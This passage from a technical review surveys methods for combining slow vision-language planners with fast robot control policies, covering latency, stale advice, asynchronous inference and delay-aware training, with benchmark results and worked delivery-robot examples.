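A simpler method, hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), replaces the subgoal in each of the planner's records with the state the robot reached, as in hindsight experience replay. *Reinforcement Learning* credits it with giving the planner a stable learning target. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) objects that the new subgoals fit the old policy and not the current one. The target is stable because every relabelled record shows a policy that reached its subgoal. The current policy might not reach the same subgoal, so a planner trained only on such records could overestimate what the policy can carry out.

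A frozen VLM avoids the problem because it doesn't learn from past returns, but it also never learns which of its subgoals fail. If engineers train the VLM with reward alongside the policy, HIRO's correction should be easy to apply to subgoals that are waypoints. There is no obvious way to generate small variations of a verbal command, so the algorithm would need a list of alternative sentences to test.

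### Training both levels on shared successes

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) adapts the planner and policy to each other in alternating rounds. In this system, called ORCHID, the planner generates eight images showing how the scene should look at successive stages of the task. The policy receives the current image and the next target image and outputs eight actions. The planner is an image-generating model with 200 million parameters, far smaller than most VLMs.

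The planner and the policy first learn from human demonstrations. In each round after that, they attempt tasks together in simulation, with up to five tries from each starting situation, and the program keeps the first success. From these successes, the planner learns to generate images of states the policy reached, and the policy learns the actions that worked under the planner's guidance. The only feedback is success or failure, but both models learn by imitation, which avoids the instability of training an image generator with RL.

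On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm receives five instructions in a row, the initial system completed 2.69 tasks on average before failing. The average rose to 4.28 after three rounds and 4.52 after a fourth, longer round. The share of runs in which it completed all five tasks rose from 29% to 78%. FLOWER, a VLA about twice the size of ORCHID, averaged 4.35.

To separate the effect of adaptation from that of extra data, Grislain and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with an equal number of successes from the first round:

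| Planner trained on | Policy trained on | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.69 |
| Joint successes | Demonstrations | 2.45 |
| Demonstrations | Joint successes | 2.86 |
| Joint successes | Joint successes | 2.89 |

Retraining only the planner brought its target images closer to what the policy could reach, but the robot completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues attribute the drop to details that an image leaves out, such as the angle of approach. The policy had learned to fill in those details for targets taken from human demonstrations, and the new planner's targets followed a different pattern.

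Retraining the policy alone gained 0.17 tasks, and retraining both models gained 0.20. Either gain is a small part of the full system's improvement, most of which probably depends on accumulating more data over several rounds.

The adapted policy also became more dependent on its planner. With target images from human demonstrations, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original policy. Engineers who later replace the planner may lose some of the gains from co-adaptation.

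ORCHID needs some initial success to learn from. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If the policy succeeds on each try with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is 57% when p is 0.156, the starting success rate in one of the experiments. That system had only ten demonstrations per task and reached 72.6% success after ten rounds. When p is 0.01, the chance is 5%, and Grislain and colleagues report that training stalls when initial success is close to zero. The computation required also grows with the dataset, because the best version retrains both models from scratch each round. A version that only fine-tunes them needs less computation and averaged 3.80 tasks on CALVIN.

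An RL policy could similarly practise on subgoals from the real planner, with rewards for reaching them and for completing the task. The CALVIN results make this look promising, but they don't show that reward-based updates would be as stable.

### One model that reasons and acts

Lin, Nai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OneTwoVLA* that when reasoning and action belong to separate models, neither has information about what the other can do, so the planner sends commands that the policy can't execute. They instead train a single VLA for both jobs. At each decision, the model first outputs a marker that selects reasoning or action. When it reasons, it writes a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of progress and the next step. Otherwise, it generates actions based on its latest reasoning.

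The researchers compared this single model with a dual system on three long tasks: cooking tomato and egg, preparing hotpot and mixing cocktails. The dual system used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its planner and π0, fine-tuned to follow the planner's commands, as its policy. Over 20 trials per task, the single model averaged 87% success and the dual system 63%. All the action models learned by imitation.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining the models. The single model had trained on reasoning written for these tasks, while Gemini was a general-purpose planner. Gemini was also slow. In some trials the oil bottle slipped from the gripper, and the planner's warning came only after the arm had reached the pouring position. Lin and colleagues' example of an infeasible command is to add green onion when there was none on the table. No policy could have carried that out, so the planner's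 mistake was about the scene rather than the policy's abilities. A stronger test would use a separate planner trained on the same data as the single model and running at a similar speed.

Using one model for both planning and control also doesn't guarantee that it learns which plans it can carry out. Training on demonstrations keeps its plans close to things the robot has done, which should help in familiar tasks. But on four tasks with new kinds of instruction, the single model succeeded 10% of the time. Adding 16,000 synthetic examples of images paired with instructions and reasoning raised this to 70% without changing the design.

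The single model also has practical drawbacks. Lin and colleagues chose by hand which moments in the training data called for reasoning, and they warn that generating actions could become a bottleneck as the model grows. The robot also pauses for 2 to 3 seconds whenever the model reasons. Lin and colleagues suggest that future versions could reason and act at the same time, but the actions would once again depend on reasoning about an earlier scene.

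## The cost of thinking while the world moves

How much a robot loses by waiting for a slow model or acting on an old answer depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse.

### Latency, throughput and staleness

Throughput is the number of answers per second. It differs both from latency, the time that each answer takes, and from staleness, the age of the observation behind the answer in use. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of research on keeping data fresh in networks, write this age as

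Δ(t) = t − u(t),

where t is the current time and u(t) is the time stamp of the freshest update received. The age grows by one second per second and drops each time a newer answer arrives. If every answer takes L seconds and a new one arrives every D seconds, the age starts at L, rises to L + D and averages L + D/2.

For the delivery robot's back-to-back calls, L and D are both 2 seconds, so the age of the advice runs from 2 to 4 seconds and averages 3. At 1.4 m/s, the robot has moved between 2.8 m and 5.6 m since the camera took the picture. Engineers could run several copies of the planner in parallel, or make one copy faster:

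| Arrangement | Answers per second | Age on arrival | Age when replaced | Distance moved since the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner, 2 s per call | 0.5 | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | 2.8 to 5.6 m |
| Four copies, started 0.5 s apart | 2 | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 2.8 to 3.5 m |
| Twenty copies, started 0.1 s apart | 10 | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 2.8 to 2.9 m |
| One planner, 1 s per call | 1 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.4 to 2.8 m |

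Running extra copies of the planner shortens the wait for the next answer, but each answer is still based on an equally old observation. Only the faster planner could warn the robot in time about wet concrete 2.5 m ahead.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, measured a similar limit for software that detects objects in street video. They scored each detector on where objects were at the moment of scoring, instead of where they had been in the frame it processed. Average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Better scheduling, tracking and motion forecasting raised it to 17.8, and adding unlimited simulated processors raised it only to 20.3. *Chanakya* (2021) also notes that more processors raise throughput but don't reduce latency.

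Calling the planner as often as possible doesn't always give the freshest advice. *Update or Wait* (2016) gives the example of an update that arrives instantly. A second update sent at the same moment carries no new information, so a short wait would have made it more useful. Waiting can help when call times vary a lot, but with the delivery robot's constant 2-second calls, it would only make the advice older.

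### How simulators hide the delay

Standard RL models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which waits for each action before advancing one step. The agent gets the same return whether it computes for a millisecond or an hour, so training doesn't reward it for answering quickly. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the real world keeps moving while the agent deliberates, so the environment may advance several steps before the action arrives.

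Current large models complete far fewer tasks when the clock keeps running while they think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 web tasks and games, with no fast policy to act while they reasoned. With the clock paused during each call, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. In real time they completed 14% and 24%, and the best of 12 models completed 44%. More reasoning helped all six models tested with the clock paused, but in real time it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%.

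Speed alone wasn't enough. One model that answered in under a second completed only 8% of the tasks on all three attempts.

The loss also depends on how fast the scene changes. In *GTAGym* (2026), a set of tasks in a commercial action game, GPT-6.1-Sol still completed every on-foot and indoor navigation task when the game kept running during its calls. Its success rate on following, interception and police-evasion tasks fell to zero.

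Small RL policies have much shorter delays, but even these can matter when a robot is in contact with objects. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm whose policy runs at 10 Hz with a total latency of about 40 ms, including 5 ms for the policy's computation. The arm moved smoothly, although training had not included varied delays. When the researchers raised the computation time to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially. If the sensor and processing delays stayed the same, the total latency was about 95 ms, nearly one control tick.

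A fast model may score lower in real time because of delay or because it makes worse decisions. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. They trained a small model to imitate a scripted teacher in a first-person shooting game, then made the teacher wait for a reply from the model's server before each decision. The accuracy the teacher lost by waiting measured the effect of delay, and the remaining gap between the waiting teacher and the model measured the effect of worse decisions.

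On a Windows computer, delay and worse decisions each lowered shooting accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points. On a Linux computer that almost never skipped a step of the game, delay no longer lowered accuracy, but worse decisions still lowered it by 5.6 points. A faster model would not have helped there. Engineers could use the same test to diagnose an RL policy if they had a competent teacher that they could slow down in this way.

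### Three sources of lost reward

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj et al., 2024) analyses an environment that does not pause while the agent computes its next action. Whenever no action is ready, a fixed default behaviour β, such as standing still or repeating the last command, takes over. The analysis uses three average times: τ_M for one environment step, τ_θ for the model's latency, and τ_I for the interval between the agent's actions.

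Regret is the reward lost compared with an ideal policy that acts optimally at every step without delay. Riemer and colleagues divide the regret over a period τ into three parts:

Δ_realtime(τ) = Δ_learn(τ) + Δ_inaction(τ) + Δ_delay(τ).

| Part | Why the agent loses reward | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It tries poor actions while it is still learning | At least in proportion to √(τ/τ_I) |
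| Inaction | The default behaviour acts in its place | In proportion to (τ/τ_I)·(τ_I − τ_M)/τ_M |
| Delay | It chose the action for an earlier state | At least in proportion to (τ/τ_I)·E[1 − p^k] |

Here k is the number of environment steps during one call, τ_θ/τ_M rounded up, and E is the average over varying call times. The number p measures the environment's predictability. Each state-action pair has a most likely next state, and p is the lowest of those states' probabilities.

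The result assumes that the three times vary independently and that learning keeps up with every interaction. The bounds describe a worst case in which the default behaviour is always a bad choice, so they don't predict the loss for a particular robot.

Suppose the delivery robot had no fast policy and its 2-second planner chose every action, one call after another. Then τ_M is 0.1 seconds and τ_I is 2 seconds. In one minute the planner would choose 30 actions, and the default behaviour would control

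30 × (2 − 0.1)/0.1 = 570

of the 600 ticks. Learning regret per minute can shrink as training continues, because a square root grows ever more slowly. Inaction regret per minute stays the same however long the agent trains.

Staggered asynchronous inference keeps the agent from sitting idle by starting twenty copies of the planner 0.1 seconds apart, so that an action arrives at every tick. The algorithm adjusts each copy's waiting time to keep the copies evenly spaced, because copies that finished together would overwrite one another's actions. The number of copies and the total compute needed both grow roughly in proportion to the model's latency.

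Staggering can't remove the delay, since each action still responds to a scene 2 seconds old. If p is 0.99 per tick, the chance that the worst-case environment has changed during the call is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

If p is 0.9, the chance is 88%. In a fully deterministic environment, the chance is zero because the agent can predict what will happen while it computes. A tighter version of the bound counts only changes that alter the best action. For the delivery robot, a child stepping into its path would count, but a blowing leaf would not.

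Riemer and colleagues tested staggering with RL agents playing real-time versions of console games. In Tetris, agents that made one call at a time did no better than random play, even with the delays of a 1-million-parameter model. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with the delays of a 1-billion-parameter model. These runs used a small network and imposed the delays measured for larger ones, so they separate the effect of delay from any benefit of a larger model.

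Delays did less harm in predictable games, as the analysis suggests. In Krull, which is fairly predictable, agents beat human scores despite long delays. In Boxing, where the opponent behaves very randomly, a delay of three frames (50 ms) made human-level play very difficult.

Action chunks can also fill the gaps between calls. But the later actions in a chunk are based on an old observation, and the number of possible chunks grows exponentially with their length, which makes RL harder. With five commands to choose from, there are 625 possible chunks of length four.

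In a two-model robot, the fast policy replaces the default policy β. Riemer and colleagues treat β as fixed and poor, but they suggest that future work could train a second model with a shorter latency to act as a safe default. The delivery robot could then steer competently during the 570 ticks it would otherwise spend standing still. The planner's advice would still be old when it arrived, but the delay would matter less wherever the fast policy could manage without it.

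### Commands already on their way

Delay also makes RL less stable. Most RL algorithms rely on the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A delayed policy has to choose an action without knowing the current state.

Suppose the delivery robot's fast policy works from an image one tick old, which shows a kerb 20 cm ahead. If the command sent since then was "full speed", the robot covers 14 cm before the new command takes effect, leaving 6 cm. If it was "brake", more room remains. The same image and new command can lead to different results depending on the command sent in between.

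Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show where this enters the mathematics. With a delay of one step, the probability of the next state s′ becomes a sum, over the possible current states s_t and previous actions a_{t−1}, of

π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−2}) · P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · P(s′ | s_t, a_t).

The first factor is the policy π, which changes as it learns. As a result, the environment's rules effectively keep changing for the algorithm during training, even if the environment itself is deterministic.

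Adding the pending action to the state, so that the policy receives (s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), removes the shifting factor because the action is now known. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, for a policy that takes exactly one step to compute, ordinary turn-based training on this larger state is equivalent to acting in real time. For a delay of d steps, the state must include all d pending actions. The added actions restore the Markov property but don't update the observation, so the robot still can't respond to a cyclist who appeared during the delay.

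Adding pending actions works best for short, fixed delays. With five steering commands and a 20-tick delay, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. A neural network doesn't have to list them all, but its training will include very few of them. When calls are staggered, some of the pending actions also haven't been chosen yet when a call begins. The delivery robot's planner has the same problem because the fast policy hasn't chosen its next 20 actions. Muppidi and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole call, including the fast policy's actions during it, as one long step.

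Anokin and colleagues also studied delay inside a single policy. Its layers can work in parallel on successive observations, like stations on an assembly line. This raises throughput, but an observation must still pass through every layer before it affects an action. They add shortcuts that carry newer observations past some of the layers, and they give the policy a record of its recent observations and actions. The policy then bases each action on quick, crude processing of the latest observation and more refined processing of older ones.

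On simulated walking robots, policies trained by RL with a delay at each layer often matched policies that computed instantly. The one-legged Hopper lost no performance even when each layer took four simulation steps, and the Walker and Ant robots lost none at one or two steps per layer.

The main exception was the running robot HalfCheetah, whose return was about a third lower at one step per layer. Training the same network to copy a successful undelayed policy gave a similar result, so the network's limited capacity caused the drop, not the RL algorithm. On a set of small arcade games, the best shortcut design averaged 52% of the undelayed score. These networks had at most five layers and fixed delays of a few steps, so the results support this remedy for a fast policy but not for a planner that takes 20 ticks.

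### Taking the large model out of the control loop

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, distinguish two kinds of staleness in a robot that combines a fast policy with a slow planner. Execution delay is the time between the fast policy's observation and the moment its actions become available. Context staleness is how much older the planner's observation is than the fast policy's. In a synchronous system, where the two models run one after the other, execution delay includes the planner's full latency. When the models run independently, execution delay includes only the fast policy's latency, and the planner's latency becomes context staleness.

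DASH runs a frozen VLM and a fast policy as separate processes. The policy has its own camera encoder and reads the VLM's newest internal features whenever it needs them. Preparing the images takes 15 ms and computing the actions takes 35 ms, so the execution delay is 50 ms whatever the size of the VLM.

The researchers tested this on 50 simulated manipulation tasks in RoboTwin. This simulator normally pauses while a policy computes, so they changed it to keep running. The success rates come from 250 episodes per system:

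| VLM size (parameters) | Synchronous control rate | DASH control rate | Synchronous success | DASH success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 9.7 Hz | 20 Hz | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 7.6 Hz | 20 Hz | 66.4% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 Hz | 20 Hz | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.1 Hz | 20 Hz | 62.7% | 65.9% |

The control rates strongly support the design, but the success rates are weaker evidence. With 250 episodes, gaps of 1 to 6 points could partly be chance, although DASH was ahead at every model size. The largest VLM also did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one, even though the control rate stayed constant.

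Unless it was trained on deliberately old VLM features, the asynchronous system did no better than the synchronous one at any model size. Removing the policy's own encoder, which processes fresh camera input, also reduced success with the 4-billion-parameter VLM from 69.5% to 55.0%.

On a real humanoid robot, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 of 24 for the synchronous system. With so few trials, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percentage points. The two systems also blended overlapping action chunks differently, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in success rates to the blending. The trials therefore don't isolate the benefit of running the models independently.

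Because DASH's fast policy was trained by imitation, its success rates may not carry over to an RL policy, but its timing results should if the RL policy is of similar size. DASH was also tested under easier conditions than a busy sidewalk. Even the largest VLM took only 193 ms per call, about a tenth of the delivery robot's planning time, and the objects mostly stayed still.

### When asynchrony pays

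The speed gained from asynchrony depends heavily on the hardware and the network. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLA-Perf, a mathematical model that estimates a system's speed from the computation and data transfer it requires. A real implementation of the π0 robot model reached 73% to 83% of the speed VLA-Perf predicted. VLA-Perf estimates only speed, so it can't show whether a robot would complete more tasks.

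For π0 running on a powerful remote processor, the gain from overlapping computation with data transfer ranges from negligible to very large:

| Connection to the processor | Latency | Synchronous rate | Asynchronous rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wired network | 3.3 ms | 301.4 Hz | 314.4 Hz | 1.04 times |
| WiFi 7 | 8.4 ms | 119.7 Hz | 314.4 Hz | 2.63 times |
| 5G | 27.8 ms | 35.9 Hz | 215.3 Hz | 5.99 times |
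| 4G and a distant data centre | 273.4 ms | 3.7 Hz | 50.5 Hz | 13.79 times |

Over the slowest connection, the robot receives an answer about every 20 ms, with about 14 requests in progress at any moment. But each answer is based on a picture taken 273 ms earlier. At 1.4 m/s, the delivery robot would move 38 cm in that time, the same distance as with synchronous requests.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated the gain from splitting the model into a slow VLM and a fast action model. With the VLM limited to 5 updates a second, the action model ran 2.26 times as fast as the unsplit system over the fast wired network, but only 1.06 times as fast over 5G. Both models ran on the remote processor, so every image the action model used still had to cross the network.

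A mobile robot could run the fast model on board and leave only the VLM on the server. But if the fast model reads the VLM's internal features, the robot has to download them, which would take about 258 ms per update over 5G. In most of the cases that Jiang and colleagues examined, this split was slower than running everything on the robot. A planner that sends a short command or a few waypoints would avoid most of that download, but it would give the fast model less detailed information.

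## Acting on advice about a scene that has changed

Advice can still be correct after a delay. If the delivery robot's planner answers "stay on the sidewalk", the answer is still good when it arrives 2 seconds later, and it will probably still be good in ten minutes. "Turn left now" is useless after 2 seconds, because the robot has driven 2.8 m past the place where it should have turned. A faster planner would not fix advice that was wrong from the start, such as advice based on a misread sign.

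| Advice | What it depends on | How long it lasts | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay on the sidewalk" | The layout of the street | Minutes or longer | Usually nothing |
| "Turn left now" | The robot's own position | A fraction of a second | A record of how far the robot has moved |
| "Pass the pedestrian on her right" | Another person's movement | A second or two | A new observation |
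| "Deliver to the side door", from a misread sign | A mistake by the planner | It was never right | A better answer |

The robot can use odometry, which measures its movement from its wheels, to update advice that depends only on its own position. If the planner's answer was "turn left 3 m ahead" and the robot has since driven 2.8 m, the program can change the distance to 0.2 m. Odometry doesn't measure where the pedestrian went.

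A simple model shows how much the content matters. Suppose a fact about the scene lasts T seconds on average and is equally likely to change at any moment. The chance that it still holds after Δ seconds is

exp(−Δ/T).

If a gap between pedestrians lasts 3 seconds on average, it has a 51% chance of still being there after 2 seconds and a 26% chance after 4. If a parked van stays for 10 minutes on average, it has over a 99% chance of still being there after 4 seconds. A single age limit for all advice would therefore either keep outdated advice about gaps or discard good advice about vans.

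### Training a policy on advice of different ages

A policy that has trained only with fresh advice can fail when the advice is old, even if its own camera images are current. Dey and colleagues prevent this by mixing times during training. For each example they take the current image from a recorded demonstration and compute the VLM's features from an earlier frame of the same recording. They choose the age d, in control steps, at random:

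P(d = 0) = p₀, and P(d = k) = (1 − p₀)/d_max for each k from 1 to d_max.

The policy also receives d as an input, so it can learn to interpret features that are 2 steps old differently from features that are 40 steps old.

To test the effect, the researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter system with different age ranges and then slowed the VLM. Each success rate comes from 500 episodes on LIBERO, the set of simulated robot-arm tasks:

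| Ages in training | VLM in step with the policy | VLM at 5 Hz | 2.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 0.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Up to 8 steps | 79.5% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Up to 40 steps | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Up to 80 steps | 81.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

When the policy was trained on advice up to 40 steps old, slowing the VLM from 5 Hz to 0.5 Hz lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, which could be chance. When training didn't vary the age of the advice, the same change cut the success rate from 63% to almost zero. All four versions of the policy had current camera images, so those alone didn't prevent the failure. Training with the narrow range of 8 steps helped only while the age of the advice stayed roughly within that range. LIBERO normally runs at 20 steps a second, so 8 steps take 0.4 seconds,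 the interval between VLM answers at 2.5 Hz.

Features from 2 seconds ago are mostly still correct in these LIBERO tasks, though, because the instruction stays the same and little moves except what the arm moves. The policy may also have learned to rely less on the VLM, and we can't distinguish that from skilful use of old features by success rates alone. Changing the features while holding the image fixed, as Xie and colleagues did with waypoints, would help show how much the policy relies on them.

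Dey and colleagues also tested scenes that did change. In one test, the program moved the target object 5 cm sideways as the gripper came within 10 cm of it. The asynchronous system succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a conventional system of similar size that runs its VLM and action model in sequence. In another test, the arm had to catch a rolling object that was knocked off course by up to 100° partway through. The asynchronous system succeeded 44.7% of the time and the conventional one 12.7%. In both tests, the VLM's advice about which object to pick up was still right, and only the object's position was out of date. The fast policy could get the new position from its own cameras, but it still failed about half the time.

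Similar training works on a real robot. In *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*, Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to scoop popcorn into a cup. During training, the VLM's image lagged behind the policy's by a random delay of up to 25 camera frames. They set the longest delay at roughly two VLM cycles because an answer can get about that old before the next one replaces it. For the delivery robot, the same rule gives a maximum delay of 40 ticks.

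With the cup in familiar places, the robot completed 18 of 20 trials, compared with 17 of 20 for π0. With the cup in places absent from the training data, the robot completed 5 of 10, compared with 1 of 10 for π0. The comparison involves few trials and two quite different systems, so it is weak evidence of how much the random delays contributed.

All of these policies learned by imitation. RL has no recordings to mix, so the simulator has to produce the delay. It can send the planner an image, withhold the answer for 20 ticks while the policy keeps driving, and then release it. The policy would then train on advice between 20 and 40 ticks old, the same age as the advice it would receive on the street. Varying the delay would prepare the policy for a slower processor or a poor network connection.

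### The same idea under reward

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way in *TIC-VLA*. As with the delivery robot, the policy runs at 10 Hz and the VLM gives an answer about every 2 seconds. The robot follows written instructions through a simulated warehouse, hospital, office and sidewalk with people walking around. At each tick, the policy receives the current image, the VLM's latest features, their age, and how far the robot has moved and turned since the VLM's image was taken. This last input addresses the "turn left now" problem.

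The policy first learned by imitation, with ages drawn evenly from 0 to 10 seconds. Huang and colleagues then froze the VLM and continued training the policy with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The reward favoured progress towards the goal and penalised collisions and unsuitable speeds, and the program added random delays to the VLM's answers. They tested each version on 85 navigation tasks:

| Version | Success | Tasks with a collision |
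|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without delay-aware training | 30.6% | 40.0% |
| Imitation with delays, but no record of the robot's movement | 41.2% | 36.5% |
| Imitation with delays and the record of movement | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| The same, followed by RL | 55.3% | 28.2% |

RL added seven successes in 85 tasks, which is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that the RL-trained policy succeeded more often than the imitation-trained policy at every planner delay tested, and that the imitation-trained policy's success rate fell noticeably as the delay grew. Collision rates changed little with planner delay, probably because the policy uses its current image to avoid people. On a real four-legged robot whose VLM took 3.4 seconds per answer, success rose from 70% to 85% in 20 trials.

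In another test, the VLM skipped its written reasoning and answered 4 times a second instead of once every 2 seconds, but the success rate fell from 55.3% to 40.0%. A policy that has learned to handle delay can therefore benefit more from older advice based on written reasoning than from newer advice produced without it.

The RL stage started from a policy that could already use delayed advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether reward alone could teach that skill. Training from scratch would need far more simulated driving, with a VLM call every 20 ticks for every simulated robot. Huang and colleagues' VLM has only 1 billion parameters, and calling a larger one this often would take a lot of compute. Engineers could instead have the simulator generate the commands and delay them by as long as the VLM would take.

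### Planning at 5 Hz and driving at 20 Hz

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, tested a language-guided car in CARLA, a driving simulator that advances in 50 ms ticks. They started from LMDrive, an existing system with a 7-billion-parameter VLM. LMDrive is too slow to respond at every tick, so it computes a new command every second tick and repeats the old one in between.

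Li and colleagues kept this VLM frozen and added a fast policy with 337 million parameters. The VLM takes in a new frame every fourth tick, or 5 times a second, and stores its internal results. At every tick, the policy reads these results along with the current frame and outputs a short path. The researchers trained the policy by imitation, hiding a random number of the VLM's most recent frames. Hiding frames reduced the average error of the predicted path from 3.7 to 3.1 cm even when the VLM's results were up to date.

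The new system differs from LMDrive in two ways: it has a better policy and it acts twice as often. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues also ran the new policy at 10 Hz, with each command repeated once. The test used 32 short routes in the town where the policy had trained:

| Measure | LMDrive, 10 Hz | New policy, 10 Hz | New policy, 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route completed | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
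| Departures from the route per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Timeouts per km | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| Infraction score (1 is faultless) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Overall driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |

Most of the gain in route completion came from the new policy. Fresher control then raised completion from 82.1% to 94.0% and cut red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. But it did not improve the overall driving score, which combines completion with penalties for infractions. The two scores, 34.0 and 32.9, differ by less than the spread between repeated runs, which was as large as 1.6 points, and the 10 Hz version of the new policy was run only once.

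Collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 per kilometre with LMDrive to 11.2 with the new policy at 20 Hz. Li and colleagues conclude that exposure explains only part of this increase. The new policy drove 2.5 times as far and met traffic that LMDrive never reached, but the rate already accounts for distance. The new policy was better at following the road, with collisions with fixed objects falling from 10.3 to 2.2 per kilometre and driving outside the lane falling from 7.9 to 1.1.

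The comparison between 10 and 20 Hz isolates the effect of how often the fast policy responds to new images. It doesn't test advice as old as the delivery robot's, because at 20 Hz the VLM's stored results were never more than three ticks, or 0.15 seconds, behind. The simulator also waits for each command, even though a full step took 58 ms, slightly longer than the 50 ms tick. In real time, the car would have run at about 17 Hz.

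The researchers then tried the system in towns that the fast policy had never trained in, with one run per system in each. The VLM and image encoder had trained on all the towns, so only the policy was in unfamiliar territory:

| Test | Completed: LMDrive | Completed: new policy | Driving score: LMDrive | Driving score: new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unseen town, 23 short routes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 20.5 | 23.2 |
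| Second unseen town, 15 short routes | 30.7% | 94.4% | 11.6 | 28.3 |
| Third unseen town, 8 long routes | 12.7% | 85.4% | 5.98 | 2.96 |

Both systems failed on the long routes of several kilometres each. LMDrive hardly moved, which kept its penalties low. The new policy drove most of the way but hit so many vehicles and ran so many red lights that its infraction score fell to 0.04. Li and colleagues attribute this to the short training recordings, which contained few busy junctions with traffic lights. Fresher images and training with outdated advice could not make up for this lack of experience.

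RL could address this weakness more directly by penalising collisions and letting the policy practise at busy junctions. This would take a moderate amount of compute, because the VLM needs only about 21 ms to add a frame and doesn't have to generate an answer. However, if the reward gave too much weight to progress relative to avoiding other cars, RL could produce the same fast, careless driving.

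### Carrying an old choice into the current scene

Engineers can also handle old advice outside the policy, without retraining it. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for a sidewalk delivery robot with a method called Score Fusion. The "fast planner" is a policy that outputs short paths, and the "slow brain" is a general-purpose VLM. The policy comes from earlier work on training navigation models with RL, which makes the results more relevant to reward-trained policies than most results in this field.

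The method has five steps:

1. The policy proposes 64 paths, each covering the next 4 seconds, and scores them. The program draws the 18 best on the camera image and sends it to the VLM.
2. The VLM picks one path by number, or tells the robot to stop.
3. When the answer arrives, the program uses odometry to move the chosen path into the robot's current frame of reference, and cuts off the part the robot has already passed.
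4. By now the policy has proposed new paths from a new image. The program measures how close each one is to the remainder of the VLM's choice.
5. New paths close to that choice gain an advantage, which shrinks as the advice gets older. The robot follows the path with the highest total.

In symbols, the total for a path is

policy's score + λ · exp(−Δt/τ) · similarity,

where similarity is minus the average distance between the two paths, divided by a distance scale. An identical path has a similarity of zero, and every other path loses points. The constant λ sets the VLM's influence, Δt is the age of the advice, and τ sets how quickly its weight decays. For advice 2 seconds old and a τ of 4 seconds, the weight is

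exp(−2/4) ≈ 0.61.

Suppose the VLM chose a path to the left of the wet concrete, while the policy prefers to go straight on. With λ set to 1 and a distance scale of 1 m, and with invented scores, the totals are:

| New path | Policy's score | Distance from the VLM's choice | Total at 2 s | Total at 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.60 | 0.9 m | 0.60 − 0.61 × 0.9 = 0.05 | 0.60 − 0.37 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
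| Left | 0.20 | 0.1 m | 0.20 − 0.61 × 0.1 = 0.14 | 0.20 − 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.16 |

After 2 seconds, the robot goes left. After 4 seconds, the VLM's weight has dropped to 0.37 and the robot drives into the still-wet concrete. The formula gives all advice the same decay rate, whether it concerns a surface that will take hours to dry or a person who will soon move away. A better version might ask the VLM what its choice depends on and set τ accordingly.

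Old advice can also carry too much weight. On the real robot, Peng and colleagues set the distance scale to 0.3 m and τ to 5 seconds, so a path 0.9 m from the VLM's choice loses 2 points when the advice is 2 seconds old. The policy's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the VLM's advice would override the policy in any such disagreement. For this reason they recommend a variant, Probability Fusion, which turns both sets of preferences into probabilities and averages them. With their settings, the VLM's share of the average is 50% when the advice is 2 seconds old and keeps shrinking as the advice ages.

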